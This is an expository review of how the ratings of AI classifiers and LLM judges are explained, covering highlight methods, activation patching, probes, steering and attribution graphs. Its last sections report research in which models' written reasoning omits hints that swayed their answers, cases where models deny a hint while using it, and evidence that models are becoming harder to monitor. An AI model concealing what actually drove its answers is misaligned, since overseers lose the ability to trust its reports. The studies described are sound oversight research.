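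The best evidence for SHAP comes from exchanging highlights between models. Removing the top sentence SHAP had chosen for a small model often shifted a language model's rating, even though SHAP had never examined that language model. Removing more sentences then changed the rating little, which is odd if the other nine were influential too. Removing the sentences chosen by the language models affected the small models much less than removing SHAP's choices did, but SHAP had computed its choices on those small models.

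A fairer comparison would apply both methods to the same language model. Random deletions like ContextCite's, at 32 runs per segment, would take about 39,000 runs of Qwen3 for the whole test set. One could then use fresh deletions and the expected rating to compare the sentences identified by the first deletions with those Qwen3 chose itself.

### Explaining a rating that is no better than a guess

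Teachers would have learned little even from a faithful explanation, because the models rated the lessons poorly. DeBERTa V3 large, the best of the small models, had an average error of 0.96 points, the same as always guessing the median rating. Its squared error was slightly better, at 1.31 against 1.35 for a constant guess. All nine language models had larger average errors than the constant guess, from 1.02 to 1.98.

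The small models had learned to give ratings near the middle of the scale, where 81 per cent of the experts' ratings lay. Removing all ten sentences that SHAP ranked highest changed DeBERTa V3 large's rating by only 0.05 points. A highlight can correctly show why a model rated one lesson 4.1 and another 4.2 without identifying anything that made one teacher's feedback better.

Randomly selected examples of SHAP's choices for the small models include "1, 2, 3." and "635." One of the language models' choices was "You think it's not a polygon because it has a curved side." A teacher would probably find that sentence more convincing evidence about feedback. But no expert assessed the chosen sentences, so the study can't show how well either set matched the standards for good feedback.

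### Predicting human rights violations

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) consulted an expert. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They first built a new dataset, because earlier ones labelled cases as non-violations even when the court had never decided them on their merits. In one earlier training set, only 652 of the 3,549 cases labelled as non-violations were correctly labelled.

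The new classifier learned from a balanced set of violations and non-violations and reached an F1 score of 0.77. Namazov and colleagues then compared two ways of highlighting the text behind its predictions. MaRC gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights until the highlighted text preserves the prediction and the remaining text does not. It also favours short highlights of connected words. ISR tries seven scoring methods, including attention, gradients and random scores, with highlights of different lengths. For each case, it keeps the method and length that produce the highlight whose removal changes the output most.

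The table compares both with random highlights and plain attention. The first two measures are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, rescaled against a blank text so that higher scores are better. The other two measure how well the classifier predicts the court's decision from the highlights alone and from the text without them.

| Measure | Random | Attention | MaRC | ISR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
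| Normalised sufficiency (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| F1 from highlights alone (higher is better) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| F1 without highlights (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

MaRC has by far the best scores in the first two rows, but it searches for highlights with exactly the properties those rows measure. ISR selects highlights by the effect of removing them, and it does well on comprehensiveness but hardly better than random on sufficiency. These results show that the searches worked, but they are weaker evidence that the classifier normally relies on the highlighted text, because a search over thousands of tokens may find a combination that happens to preserve the output.

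Which method is better also depends on the measure. MaRC scored better on three of the four, but ISR scored slightly higher on F1 from the highlights alone. ISR also beat MaRC when the researchers removed equal shares of the text and retrained the classifier. Plain attention did best on both of these tests, although its comprehensiveness was below that of random highlights.

### What the legal expert saw

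For the expert assessment, the researchers chose ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life. One legal expert read the facts and marked the passages that supported the court's finding. A second expert then judged three sets of highlights for each case, from MaRC, ISR and the first expert. The second expert saw only the highlighted text and assessed whether it supported the finding of a violation and whether it was enough to infer one.

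MaRC's highlights failed on both questions in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's failed on both in nine. In *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a flat that ended in eviction, ISR's highlights included "agreement . 7 . on", "000 . 8 . on 28" and "the neighbours . 11 . on 5". The expert commented, "Random words, rationales do not make any sense at all."

All 25 fragments that ISR produced for this case contain a full stop, and fourteen include a paragraph number, usually followed by the start of a date. ISR draws partly on attention, so this pattern may come from attention sinks. Alternatively, the classifier may actually have responded to the numbering, for instance as a sign of how long the case was.

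MaRC's highlights were longer and sometimes close to a real reason. In *Vassallo v. Hungary*, a father complained that the authorities had been slow to deal with the removal of his children from Spain. The first expert marked a full sentence reporting that the mother went to Hungary with the children and intended to stay. MaRC marked "ibiza alone . b . went to hungary", which stops just before "with the children" and so describes an ordinary journey.

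In the ten cases, the first expert marked 91 passages totalling 3,959 tokens, while MaRC marked 168 totalling 5,183. The expert's passages were longer on average, at about 44 tokens against 31. They were often whole paragraphs that kept the order of events, which matters in fair-trial cases because readers can see a delay only from the sequence of dates.

Ten cases and one evaluating expert are a small basis for general conclusions, and Namazov and colleagues explain that the expert work had already cost thousands of euros. A preliminary study gives some evidence that the expert's poor opinion of the highlights was not just personal taste. Four experts rated individual fragments highlighted in five other cases in an earlier version of the study. A majority of them judged that only 13 of MaRC's 159 fragments and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. The experts' agreement, on a scale where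 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR.

The researchers also tried replacing the expert evaluator with language models. The best agreement with the expert was 0.40 on a similar scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. That interval is too wide to establish that a language model could do the expert's job.

### Highlights in medical records

Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) also combined removal tests with expert markings in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*. They studied classifiers that read a hospital discharge summary and assign standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and procedures, and they used the classifiers' attention weights as highlights. When one classifier, PLM-ICD, received only the 200 tokens it attended to most (11 to 16 per cent of the text), its precision fell by 10 per cent on the 50 most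 common codes and by 25 per cent on the full set. Removing the most attended tokens usually harmed PLM-ICD less than it harmed a competing classifier, probably because PLM-ICD could find the same information elsewhere in the summary.

An annotator with a medical degree marked the text that supported each code. PLM-ICD's highlights matched these markings with an F1 score of 8.8 per cent, compared with 37.3 per cent for passages chosen by the language model Gemini 2 Flash. Li and colleagues conclude that the classifiers' highlights do not align with human explanations.

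The score is low partly because the highlights are long. PLM-ICD marked 120,777 tokens in the evaluation, while the annotator marked 10,269. Even if PLM-ICD had included every token the annotator marked, its F1 score would have been only 15.7 per cent. It included 56 per cent of them. The annotators also disagreed to some extent, as a second annotator's markings matched the first's with a score of 53.3 per cent on a sample of 13 summaries.

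Gemini's better score is also no evidence of faithfulness. Gemini received the correct code and selected text to support it, so its passages explain why the code fits the patient rather than how PLM-ICD arrived at it.

In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) used pathology reports in which specialists had highlighted the words that identified where a cancer began, about 4 per cent of the text. A classifier trained on reports without these words was right in 90.0 per cent of cases, the same as one trained on full reports. A classifier trained only on the highlighted words was right in 78.0 per cent.

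The reports evidently contained useful evidence besides the specialists' words. But the researchers tested all three classifiers on full reports, so the first could still have used the highlighted words in its predictions. The third had to classify texts much longer than those it was trained on, which may have lowered its accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can learn the task from other text, but it doesn't show which text a particular prediction depends on.

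### Why an expert may reject a highlight

Namazov and colleagues take their results as a sign that the classifier's predictions lack genuine legal grounds. The results could also mean that the highlighting methods cut good reasons into useless fragments, or that a lawyer needs context that a classifier can do without. More than one of these explanations could be true, even within a single case.

If the classifier uses bad reasons, changing something legally irrelevant should change its prediction. One could test this by removing paragraph numbers, such as those in *Malayevy*, from every case and rerunning the classifier. If the predictions stayed the same, the numbers would not be a reason for them, however often ISR highlighted them. If many predictions changed, and similar small changes to the formatting did not have the same effect, the classifier would be using the numbers as a bad reason.

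The opposite test changes a fact that ought to matter. In *Bul'ková v. Slovakia*, a woman sued in March 1999 over the purchase of a flat, and the district court dismissed her claim in February 2003 after several adjourned hearings. One could change only the dates, so that the same steps took ten months instead of nearly four years. For a complaint about delay, the predicted probability of a violation should then fall. If it stayed the same across many such pairs of original and altered cases, the classifier's predictions would not depend on the length of the proceedings, which is a central legal question in such complaints.

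*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, a 2026 audit of decision models, tests highlights on 40 short descriptions of patients whose urgency a model must assess. The descriptions contain clinical signs that should affect the decision, and some also contain distracting sentences that should not. The audit measures how much of the highlighting falls on each kind of sentence, and deletes highlighted words to see whether the output changes. If a distracting sentence is highlighted and deleting it changes the decision, the model is relying on text it should ignore. If deleting it changes nothing, the highlight is probably wrong.

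If the highlighting method is at fault, restoring the rest of each sentence should help. The *Vassallo* fragment would then include the children, and the expert could judge the highlights again. The researchers would also have to test whether removing those whole sentences changes the prediction more than removing other sentences of the same length. If it does, and the expert now accepts the reasons, then the classifier was relying on passages that a lawyer recognises as relevant, and the fragments hid this. If the expert accepts the longer passages but removing them changes the prediction no more than removing other sentences, the extra words have only made the explanation more plausible.

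MaRC's highlights in *Bul'ková* suggest that this happens in some cases. They include passages about hearings that the court adjourned because the defendant did not appear, which is relevant to a complaint about delay. Extending the highlights to full sentences would help less in *Malayevy*. Its 25 highlighted fragments are spread over most of the paragraphs, so completing every sentence would highlight much of the case.

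On the third reading, a highlighted phrase could faithfully show what the classifier used to predict the outcome and still be useless as a legal reason for it. The classifier only has to separate violations from non-violations, and a phrase such as "enforcement proceedings" might help because it is more common in one group. But a lawyer who sees the phrase alone can't tell who was enforcing what, or whether the authorities did anything wrong.

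Running the first expert's passages through the classifier would help test this. If the classifier made the same prediction from those passages alone, it could at least reach that prediction from a lawyer's reasons. If it made the same prediction from MaRC's fragments but not from the expert's passages, the classifier and the expert would be using different evidence. We would also need to know how often lawyers can infer a violation from the complete facts. If they often can't, their rejection of a short highlight is only weak evidence of a fault in that particular highlight.

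Lawyers also disagree about these passages. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, a study of cases from the same court, two experts in human rights law marked the text relevant to the outcome, and their agreement was weak. They disagreed mainly because there was too little information about the legal context. A model's mismatch with one expert should therefore be compared with the mismatch between two experts, as in the medical study.

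*Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation*, a 2025 study of essay scoring, compared the evidence that human markers and a model chose when they gave the same score. In scoring how well an essay explained its main points, they chose very different passages, and both choices seemed justified. When an essay scored 0 because it had no conclusion, the human marker highlighted nothing and the model highlighted every paragraph. Highlights can't mark a missing conclusion, but adding one and scoring the essay again would show whether its absence had lowered the model's score.

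## How a score is formed inside the model

Removing a highlighted sentence can show that it affected the score, but not which criterion the model counted it under or what the model computed from it. Suppose an essay contains "The student have wrote three essay", and removing this sentence raises the grade. The model may have judged the grammar or the vocabulary to be poor, or it may have formed a low opinion of the whole essay. Researchers have begun to study this by examining and changing models' internal states during grading.

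### Copying, reading and changing internal states

Activation patching, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared with relevance propagation, copies internal values from one run of a model into another. It needs a matched pair, which is two versions of a document that differ in only one chosen respect. In the study rated 3.2, sentence C reports that forty per cent of patients left. Suppose that changing "Forty" to "Four" raises the expected rating to 3.8. The procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* then has three steps:

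1. Run the model on the "Four" version and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the "Forty" version, but overwrite the output of one component, such as an attention head, with the saved value.
3. Record the new rating, and repeat for other components and positions.

The size of the effect is

effect = (patched − damaged) / (clean − damaged)

where "damaged" is the rating of the "Forty" version and "clean" that of the "Four" version. If the patched rating is 3.5, the effect is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, so copying one value recovered half the difference. A component that does the same thing in both versions will have an effect of zero, even if the rating depends on it. The result therefore applies to the dropout figure and not to how the model rates studies in general.

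Copying clean values into the damaged run tests whether a component is enough to restore the rating, while copying damaged values into the clean run tests whether the rating needs that component. If two heads carry the same information about dropouts and either is enough, damaging one of them changes nothing, but restoring either one in the damaged run would reveal its role. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe backup heads, which take over when another head fails. In one study, backup heads made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

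The logit lens takes the state at an intermediate layer, for instance at the last position after layer 20, and applies the conversion to logits that the model normally applies only at the end. This gives a probability for each rating token, and repeating it for every layer shows at which layer the rating becomes readable. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that middle layers may store information in a form that this conversion can't read, so a rating could be present several layers before the lens shows it.

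Steering changes the state by adding a direction, a list of numbers as long as the state. To find a direction for good grammar, one can average the states for well-written essays and subtract the average for versions with grammatical errors. If the averages were (3, 1) and (2, 3), the direction would be (1, −2). One then adds a multiple of the direction at one layer during a new run and checks whether the score changes. A consistent change is evidence that the direction influences the score, although Barez and colleagues note that it may do so through unintended side effects.

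### How two judges rate a summary

*Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) applied patching and the logit lens to Themis, a version of Llama 3 8B, and Prometheus, a version of Mistral 7B. Both models have 32 layers and were trained to rate texts. They rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 5. GPT-4o had planted one error in each summary and recorded which words it changed.

Four kinds of error made the summary harder to read: a wrong preposition, a wrong tense, a misspelling and a scrambled order. The other four made it inaccurate: a swapped name, a changed number or date, a pronoun that referred to the wrong person or thing, and a reversed meaning. Vasava and Jiang drew three samples of 200 pairs for each kind of error.

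In both models, the feed-forward blocks in the first few layers responded to the error at the changed word. The attention effects then spread to the neighbouring words when the error was a wrong preposition, but stayed on the changed word when it was a swapped name or number. In Themis, attention heads in layers 13 to 15 then passed information about all eight kinds of error to the last position.

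From there, the feed-forward blocks contributed most to the score. Restoring the clean output of one such block at the last position had an average effect of 0.010 below layer 15 and 0.151 from layer 15 upwards. With the logit lens, the rating tokens had almost no probability until about layer 22. Their probability rose most steeply at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus, and at the same layers on a second collection of much shorter summaries.

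Vasava and Jiang take layers 25 and 26 as the point where the decision forms. However, the lens shows only where the rating becomes readable, and they acknowledge that it can miss information in earlier layers. The patching results suggest that much of the information that determined the rating had reached the last position about ten layers earlier.

Their claim that a narrow band of heads in layers 10 and 11 implements Themis's verdict also seems too strong. They switched off each head in turn, and 30 per cent of the heads with a noticeable effect were in those two layers. That is almost five times as many as an even spread would give, but the other 70 per cent were elsewhere. In Prometheus, the band covers six layers and contains 40 per cent of such heads, only about twice what an even spread would give.

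### What an attention map from one layer misses

Suppose a summary gives a wrong date, and someone draws an attention map from layer 20 of Themis to see whether the date lowered the rating. Information about the error has already reached the last position by layer 20, so little further attention to the date is needed there. The date could look faint on the map even if it lowered the rating by a whole point. A map from layer 5 wouldn't show the information moving to the last position either, because that happens in later layers.

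Layers 13 to 15 are a better choice, but a map of them could still point to the wrong word because the states there already contain mixed content. Vasava and Jiang patched the outputs of attention and did not test whether the weights alone point to the error. The right layers also differ between models. In Prometheus, attention at the last position mattered in layers 14 to 17, 19 to 21, and 29 to 30. No attention map covers the feed-forward blocks that turn the information into a rating.

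### Errors that the judges missed

Vasava and Jiang analysed only pairs in which the error changed the rating. For part of the analysis, the expected rating had to move by at least 0.05. A limit like this is needed because the formula for the effect divides by the difference between the two ratings. With ratings of 3.20 and 3.19, an accidental shift of 0.02 would count as an effect of 2. Only 25 to 40 per cent of the pairs with readability errors and 50 to 70 per cent of those with inaccuracies passed.

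The study therefore describes only how the two judges process errors that affect their ratings. It leaves out most of the readability errors and a third to a half of the inaccuracies, and these omitted errors may interest an auditor more. When a wrong number doesn't affect a rating, the model may not have detected it, or may have detected the mismatch with the article but given it no weight. Better instructions might fix the second problem but probably not the first. Telling the two apart would require checking whether the model's internal states contain information about the error.

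### Reading human scores from internal states

A probe is a small separate model that predicts a property of a text from a language model's internal state. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) used probes to try to predict human scores from the internal states of 25 open models with 0.13 to 10.31 billion parameters. All were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or grade essays.

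The texts were 75 responses to an English test for college students in Taiwan, each scored by human raters. For every layer, Huang and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts the human score from the model's state at the position just before its own score. They predicted each response's score with a formula fitted to the other 74. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The table gives the R² for each model's best layer, averaged over the models. A model counts as above chance if its R² was significantly higher than with randomly shuffled scores, after correcting for the choice of the best layer.

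| Task | Responses | Average length | Mean peak R² | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 21 | 47 words | 0.43 | 9 of 25 |
| Emails giving an opinion | 24 | 117 words | 0.63 | 22 of 25 |
| Essays | 30 | 214 words | 0.77 | 25 of 25 |

These values are high for essays, but the probes may partly have detected something that merely accompanies good writing. If better students wrote longer essays, a probe could predict much of the score from length alone, and comparing the result with shuffled scores wouldn't reveal this.

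The models' own scores were much worse. Their median correlation with the human scores was only 0.41, and no model reached 0.8. The information that the probes used also faded towards the end of the network. R² at the last layer was typically about two-thirds of its peak, and in 14 of the 75 combinations of model and task, predictions from that layer were worse than guessing the average. These models seem to have contained information about writing quality that their scores did not reflect.

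### Why readable information may go unused

A probe performs a calculation that researchers have added and that the model itself may never perform. The state at the last position consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These can carry traces of a text's length, language and topic that earlier layers used or that might help predict later words. Even if a probe can recover a trial's patient count from this state, the count affects the rating only if later layers use it to compute the rating.

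Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the difference between what can be read from Gemma 2 9B's state and what affects its answer. The model had to answer "True" or "False" to factual statements, and a probe predicted from the model's state whether each statement was true. The researchers split the state into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's answer. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

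They then removed 23 features that ranked highly on both lists, which changed the answer in 10.5 per cent of cases on average. Removing 23 features that ranked highly only for the probe changed it in 5.9 per cent, and removing random features changed it in 1.0 per cent. Removing a larger set of shared features changed it in 27 per cent. The features that mattered mainly to the probe had some influence on the model, but a high weight in the probe was a poor guide to how much.

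A model can also rely on positions from which probes recover little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching some positions changed the count even though probes could recover little about it from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count at the objects' positions, but patching those positions had no effect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers then have to confirm by intervening in the model.

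Barez and colleagues add that even an intervention can miss something the model uses, because internal states, like documents, can hold the same information in more than one place.

### Steering one criterion at a time

Huang and colleagues then checked whether the 25 models had separate controls for the test's six criteria, including grammar, vocabulary and cohesion. They had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite 26 highly rated responses, making each version worse on one criterion. One grammar version contains "Three tour will be give". Two trained graders independently identified the intended criterion in all 104 rewritten texts. For each criterion, the researchers computed a direction from the difference between the models' average states for the original and rewritten texts. The criteria had partly distinct directions in the emails and essays, but not in the short answers.

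If the model controls grammar separately, adding the grammar direction to an essay with damaged grammar should raise the score more than adding the vocabulary direction. The direction that matched the damage did better by only 0.0074 points, or 1.74 per cent of its effect. At the strongest setting, the matching direction raised the score by an average of 0.361 points, so the small advantage was not due to a failure of steering. For the four criteria that had an effect and could be measured reliably, none of the ten possible comparisons showed a detectable advantage for the matching direction.

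Each direction came from only 5 to 12 pairs of texts, so noise may hide some of the difference. Among the most reliable quarter of the directions, the matching direction raised the score by 0.670 points and the others by 0.605. The seven models that agreed best with human raters showed an advantage of 1.9 per cent for the matching direction, almost the same as the full group.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the criteria share one main control. But they measured only the overall score, so another explanation is possible. A model might judge grammar and vocabulary separately and then add the two. Raising either judgement by half a point would then raise the overall score by half a point, whichever of the two the essay is weak in. The matching direction would have no advantage, even though the two judgements were separate.

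One of their further checks gives some support to a shared control. When they removed the component shared by all the directions for a task, the remainder affected the score about as much as a random direction did, so most of the increase in the score came from the shared component. This component could represent a general impression of quality, or it could be where separate judgements are combined. One could distinguish these possibilities by asking a model for a grammar score and a vocabulary score, and testing whether the grammar direction changes the grammar score more than the vocabulary score.

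### What a separate grammar score may measure

The halo effect is another reason to doubt that a model's grammar score reflects a judgement of grammar. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes this effect, long known from human markers, in which an overall impression influences the scores for individual criteria. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) reports a pattern in second-language writing that would fit this. When models gave only an overall score, that score correlated strongly with human scores for individual criteria, sometimes more strongly than the models' own scores for those criteria did.

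A model's grammar score can therefore agree with a teacher's even if the model doesn't assess grammar separately, because students who write well tend to do well on most criteria. The 75 responses had no human scores for individual criteria, so Huang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the shared control of the scores was a fault of the models or also occurs in human marking.

An exam board could run a useful check without access to the model's internal states. It could add grammatical errors to an essay, leave the vocabulary and argument unchanged, and see which of the reported scores fall. If the vocabulary and argument scores fell as much as the grammar score, reporting them separately would tell the student very little. The edits would need care, because adding one kind of error can introduce another. In one of the responses rewritten with spelling mistakes, sentences had also lost their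 capital letters.

Some influences on a score seem to have partly distinct directions inside the model. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied cues that should not affect a judge's score, such as a label attributing an answer to an older model or a note that most reviewers disliked it. Adding a cue's direction to the internal state lowered the score of an answer without the cue, and subtracting it largely restored the score of an answer with the cue. Using another cue's direction instead had an effect 2 to 2.5 times weaker, though still at least 2.8 times stronger than that of a random direction. Xu and colleagues chose the layer and strength to suit the original cue, which may explain part of the difference between cues. They also estimated the directions only from cases in which the score had shifted substantially.

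### From small models to working graders

Huang and colleagues' findings on base models may not hold for models trained to grade. Vasava and Jiang repeated their tests of Themis on Llama 3 8B, the base model it was made from. Information took a similar route to the last position in both models, but the rating became readable at layer 28 in the base model and layer 26 in Themis. The feed-forward blocks below layer 15 also had more than five times as much effect on the rating in the base model. Training the model to grade had changed how it produced the score, so a trained grader might also separate criteria that a base model does not.

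Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined five instruction-tuned models with up to 27 billion parameters. They found that many of the same components in the middle and late layers were active whether a model gave a rating from 1 to 5 or a one-word verdict, while other late components were specific to one format. Gemma 3 12B, for example, rated the similarity of two sentences as 3 out of 5 but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. This shows that the form of the question can affect the verdict, although the two answers don't flatly contradict each other, because 3 is the middle of the scale.

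The results varied greatly between models. Feldhus and colleagues copied the outputs of the shared components from a prompt with a top rating into one that would otherwise have received a negative verdict. When the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, this reversed 99 per cent of the verdicts in Qwen2.5 7B but less than 1 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. A description of how one grader works internally may therefore not fit another of similar or larger size.

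The planted errors are a further limitation. Each summary contained one error, and each rewritten response was supposed to be worse on one criterion, but real weak essays usually have several faults, which may interact. The changes may also have a distinctive style because GPT-4o and Llama wrote them.

### What internal evidence adds, and its cost

Correcting a wrong date and rerunning the model is enough to show whether the date lowered the rating. Activation patching adds information about where the model registered the date and how that information reached the rating, which could help a developer learn why certain errors don't affect a judge's ratings.

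Internal states can also be used to flag scores that irrelevant cues may have lowered when there is no second version of the document to compare. Xu and colleagues used the directions for these cues to predict whether a judge would lower its score by at least one point. On three sets of questions not used to build the predictor, it ranked an affected answer and an unaffected one correctly 82 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for a language model that read only the text. A flagged score would still need checking, because an answer whose score is unaffected can produce a similar state.

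Like attention maps and relevance propagation, these methods require access to a model's internal values. Vasava and Jiang's experiments on two fairly small models took about 800 hours of GPU time, and generating the errors cost about $100. Half of the GPU time went to switching off attention heads, because testing all 1,024 heads one by one takes 1,024 runs for each document. The work also requires people who know the subject. Vasava and Jiang inspected about 20 pairs for each kind of error whenever they generated new ones, and in Huang and colleagues' study two trained graders had to check every rewritten response.

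## Written reasons and reasoning before the verdict

Some models write out their reasoning before they give a score, and that reasoning becomes part of the input they use to compute the rating token. As in the output Seo and colleagues examined, a heatmap for the rating token can therefore highlight the model's own reasoning and leave the document almost blank, even if the document determined everything in the reasoning.

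A reason written after the score can't have influenced it, because the model generates each token from earlier text only. Reasoning written before the score can influence it, although the model may still base the score directly on the document.

### Multiplying influence along the way

Suppose that a model writes two sentences about the study before rating it:

- E: "Chance decided the groups, so the comparison is fair."
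- F: "However, many patients left, which weakens the result."

Suppose also that an attribution method has measured how much each new piece of text depends on the text before it. Each row of the table shows these shares, which sum to one.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | – | – |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | – |
| Rating | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

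A heatmap of the last row alone would show the four sentences of the study as equally unimportant. To find a sentence's full share, we multiply the shares along each route from it to the rating and add the results. C, the sentence about the dropouts, contributes 0.05 directly and 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 through F, for a total of 0.40. A contributes 0.05 directly, 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 through E, and 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.075 through E and then F, for a total of 0.275. The totals for B and D are 0.23 and 0.095, so the sentence about the dropouts ranks first and the one about the university ranks last.

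Chase Walker and Rickard Ewetz turned this calculation into a method called CAGE, which they describe in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. CAGE has three steps:

1. Apply an existing attribution method to every sentence the model wrote, scoring all earlier sentences in both the prompt and the response.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide each row by its sum.
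3. Add up the products along all routes from the prompt to the chosen output.

If P is the table of shares, written as a square matrix with a row and a column for every sentence, the totals are

P + P² + P³ + … = P(I − P)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. P contains the direct influences, P² the routes through one intermediate sentence, and P³ the routes through two. Attention rollout multiplies shares in a similar way, but from layer to layer inside the model instead of from sentence to sentence. The methods that Walker and Ewetz compared with CAGE use only the scores for the prompt and discard those for generated sentences.

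### How CAGE performed

The main comparison used Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B on two datasets. One contains questions that take several steps to answer. In the other, the model has to list three facts that the researchers chose from nine given ones. The researchers computed deletion curves for five attribution methods, with and without CAGE, by replacing the prompt's sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. They summarised the results with two measures.

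CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 11 per cent. On simple mathematics problems, with two smaller models added, it again did better in all 40, by an average of 16 per cent. But the 80 comparisons are not independent, because both measures come from deletion curves on the same examples. Some of the differences were also tiny, such as an area under the curve of 0.184 instead of 0.185, where lower is better.

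The choice of attribution method often mattered more than tracing the reasoning. For Llama on the multi-step questions, tracing the reasoning with CAGE lowered the area for integrated gradients from 0.474 to 0.412. Removing sentences and measuring the effect gave an area of 0.341 without CAGE and 0.307 with it.

In a separate test, the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences into the mathematics problems and checked whether the relevant ones received roughly equal shares of the attribution. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40 per cent. With the sentence-removal method on Llama 3 8B, the proportion of relevant sentences with a share in the expected range rose from 0.262 to 0.437. More than half were still outside that range, though there is no strong reason to expect a model to depend equally on every relevant sentence.

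### What the deletion tests leave open

The tests removed sentences only from the prompt. They show that CAGE ranks those sentences better, but not that influence travelled through the reasoning along the routes in the graph. Testing the route from C through F would also require changing or removing F.

Setting negative scores to zero causes a particular problem for ratings. Sentence A is a merit, so it may make "4" more likely and the rating the model gave, "3", less likely. CAGE would then discard A's direct influence on the rating, even though A affected it. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping the negative scores and not dividing by row sums, but the values grew very large and changed sign along the routes. For Qwen 3 8B with the sentence-removal method, the area under the curve was 0.214 without these constraints and 0.186 with them.

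Dividing each row by its sum also hides how strong the influences were. If the verdict was almost certain to be "3" before the model wrote E and F, both sentences might have very small scores but large shares. Rescaling an attention map can similarly exaggerate the little attention a head gives to the document.

### Separating the two routes

A more direct approach is to change the document and the reasoning separately. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, do this with causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a direct part and a part that passes through an intermediate step. Here, an auditor could use it to examine how the university in sentence D affects the expected rating. The model writes its reasoning once with D in the study and once without it. The auditor then combines each version of the study with each version of the reasoning.

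| | Reasoning written without D | Reasoning written with D |
|---|---|---|
| Study without D | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Study with D | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The direct effect of D is 2.8 − 2.7 = 0.1, and its effect through the reasoning is 3.1 − 2.7 = 0.4. Here they add up to the total effect of 0.5, but they don't always. The calculation works even if the reasoning never mentions the university, for instance if D led the model to describe the dropouts more leniently.

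This test only works if the auditor can insert a chosen reasoning text before the rating. The model may also write different reasoning each time it reads the same study, in which case the auditor should average over several versions.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Much of the research on whether written reasoning is faithful uses multiple-choice questions with a planted hint. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that hints such as an answer attributed to an expert could change a model's choice without appearing in its reasoning (recounted in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it,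 so length does not indicate completeness.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions. Depending on the model, they acknowledged between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the hints that influenced them. Low rates are therefore not inevitable, but we can infer little about one model from a high rate in another. The rates also depend on the classification method. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

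In a keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' thinking text but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young thinks this suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that a short answer leaves out most of a long line of reasoning. Either way, a student who sees only the published reason for a grade could miss an influence that appeared in the model's thinking text.

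Models have also denied seeing a hint while using it, in earlier work described by *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026). *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds unfaithful reasoning even on standard questions without added hints, although models trained to reason generally do better. There may also be less reasoning to inspect. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is part of work showing that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

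### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object that these tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text can't describe everything a large network does, so it may leave out the hint and still report other parts of the calculation correctly. They tested small Llama and Gemma models, and in at least 80 per cent of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning did not mention the hint. Replacing that reasoning with three dots changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, which shows that the reasoning affected the answers.

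Mediation analysis supports them too. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, reasoning that never mentioned the professor still carried part of the hint's effect in every combination of small model and dataset. When the hint was metadata that gave away the answer, the direct effect was generally larger.

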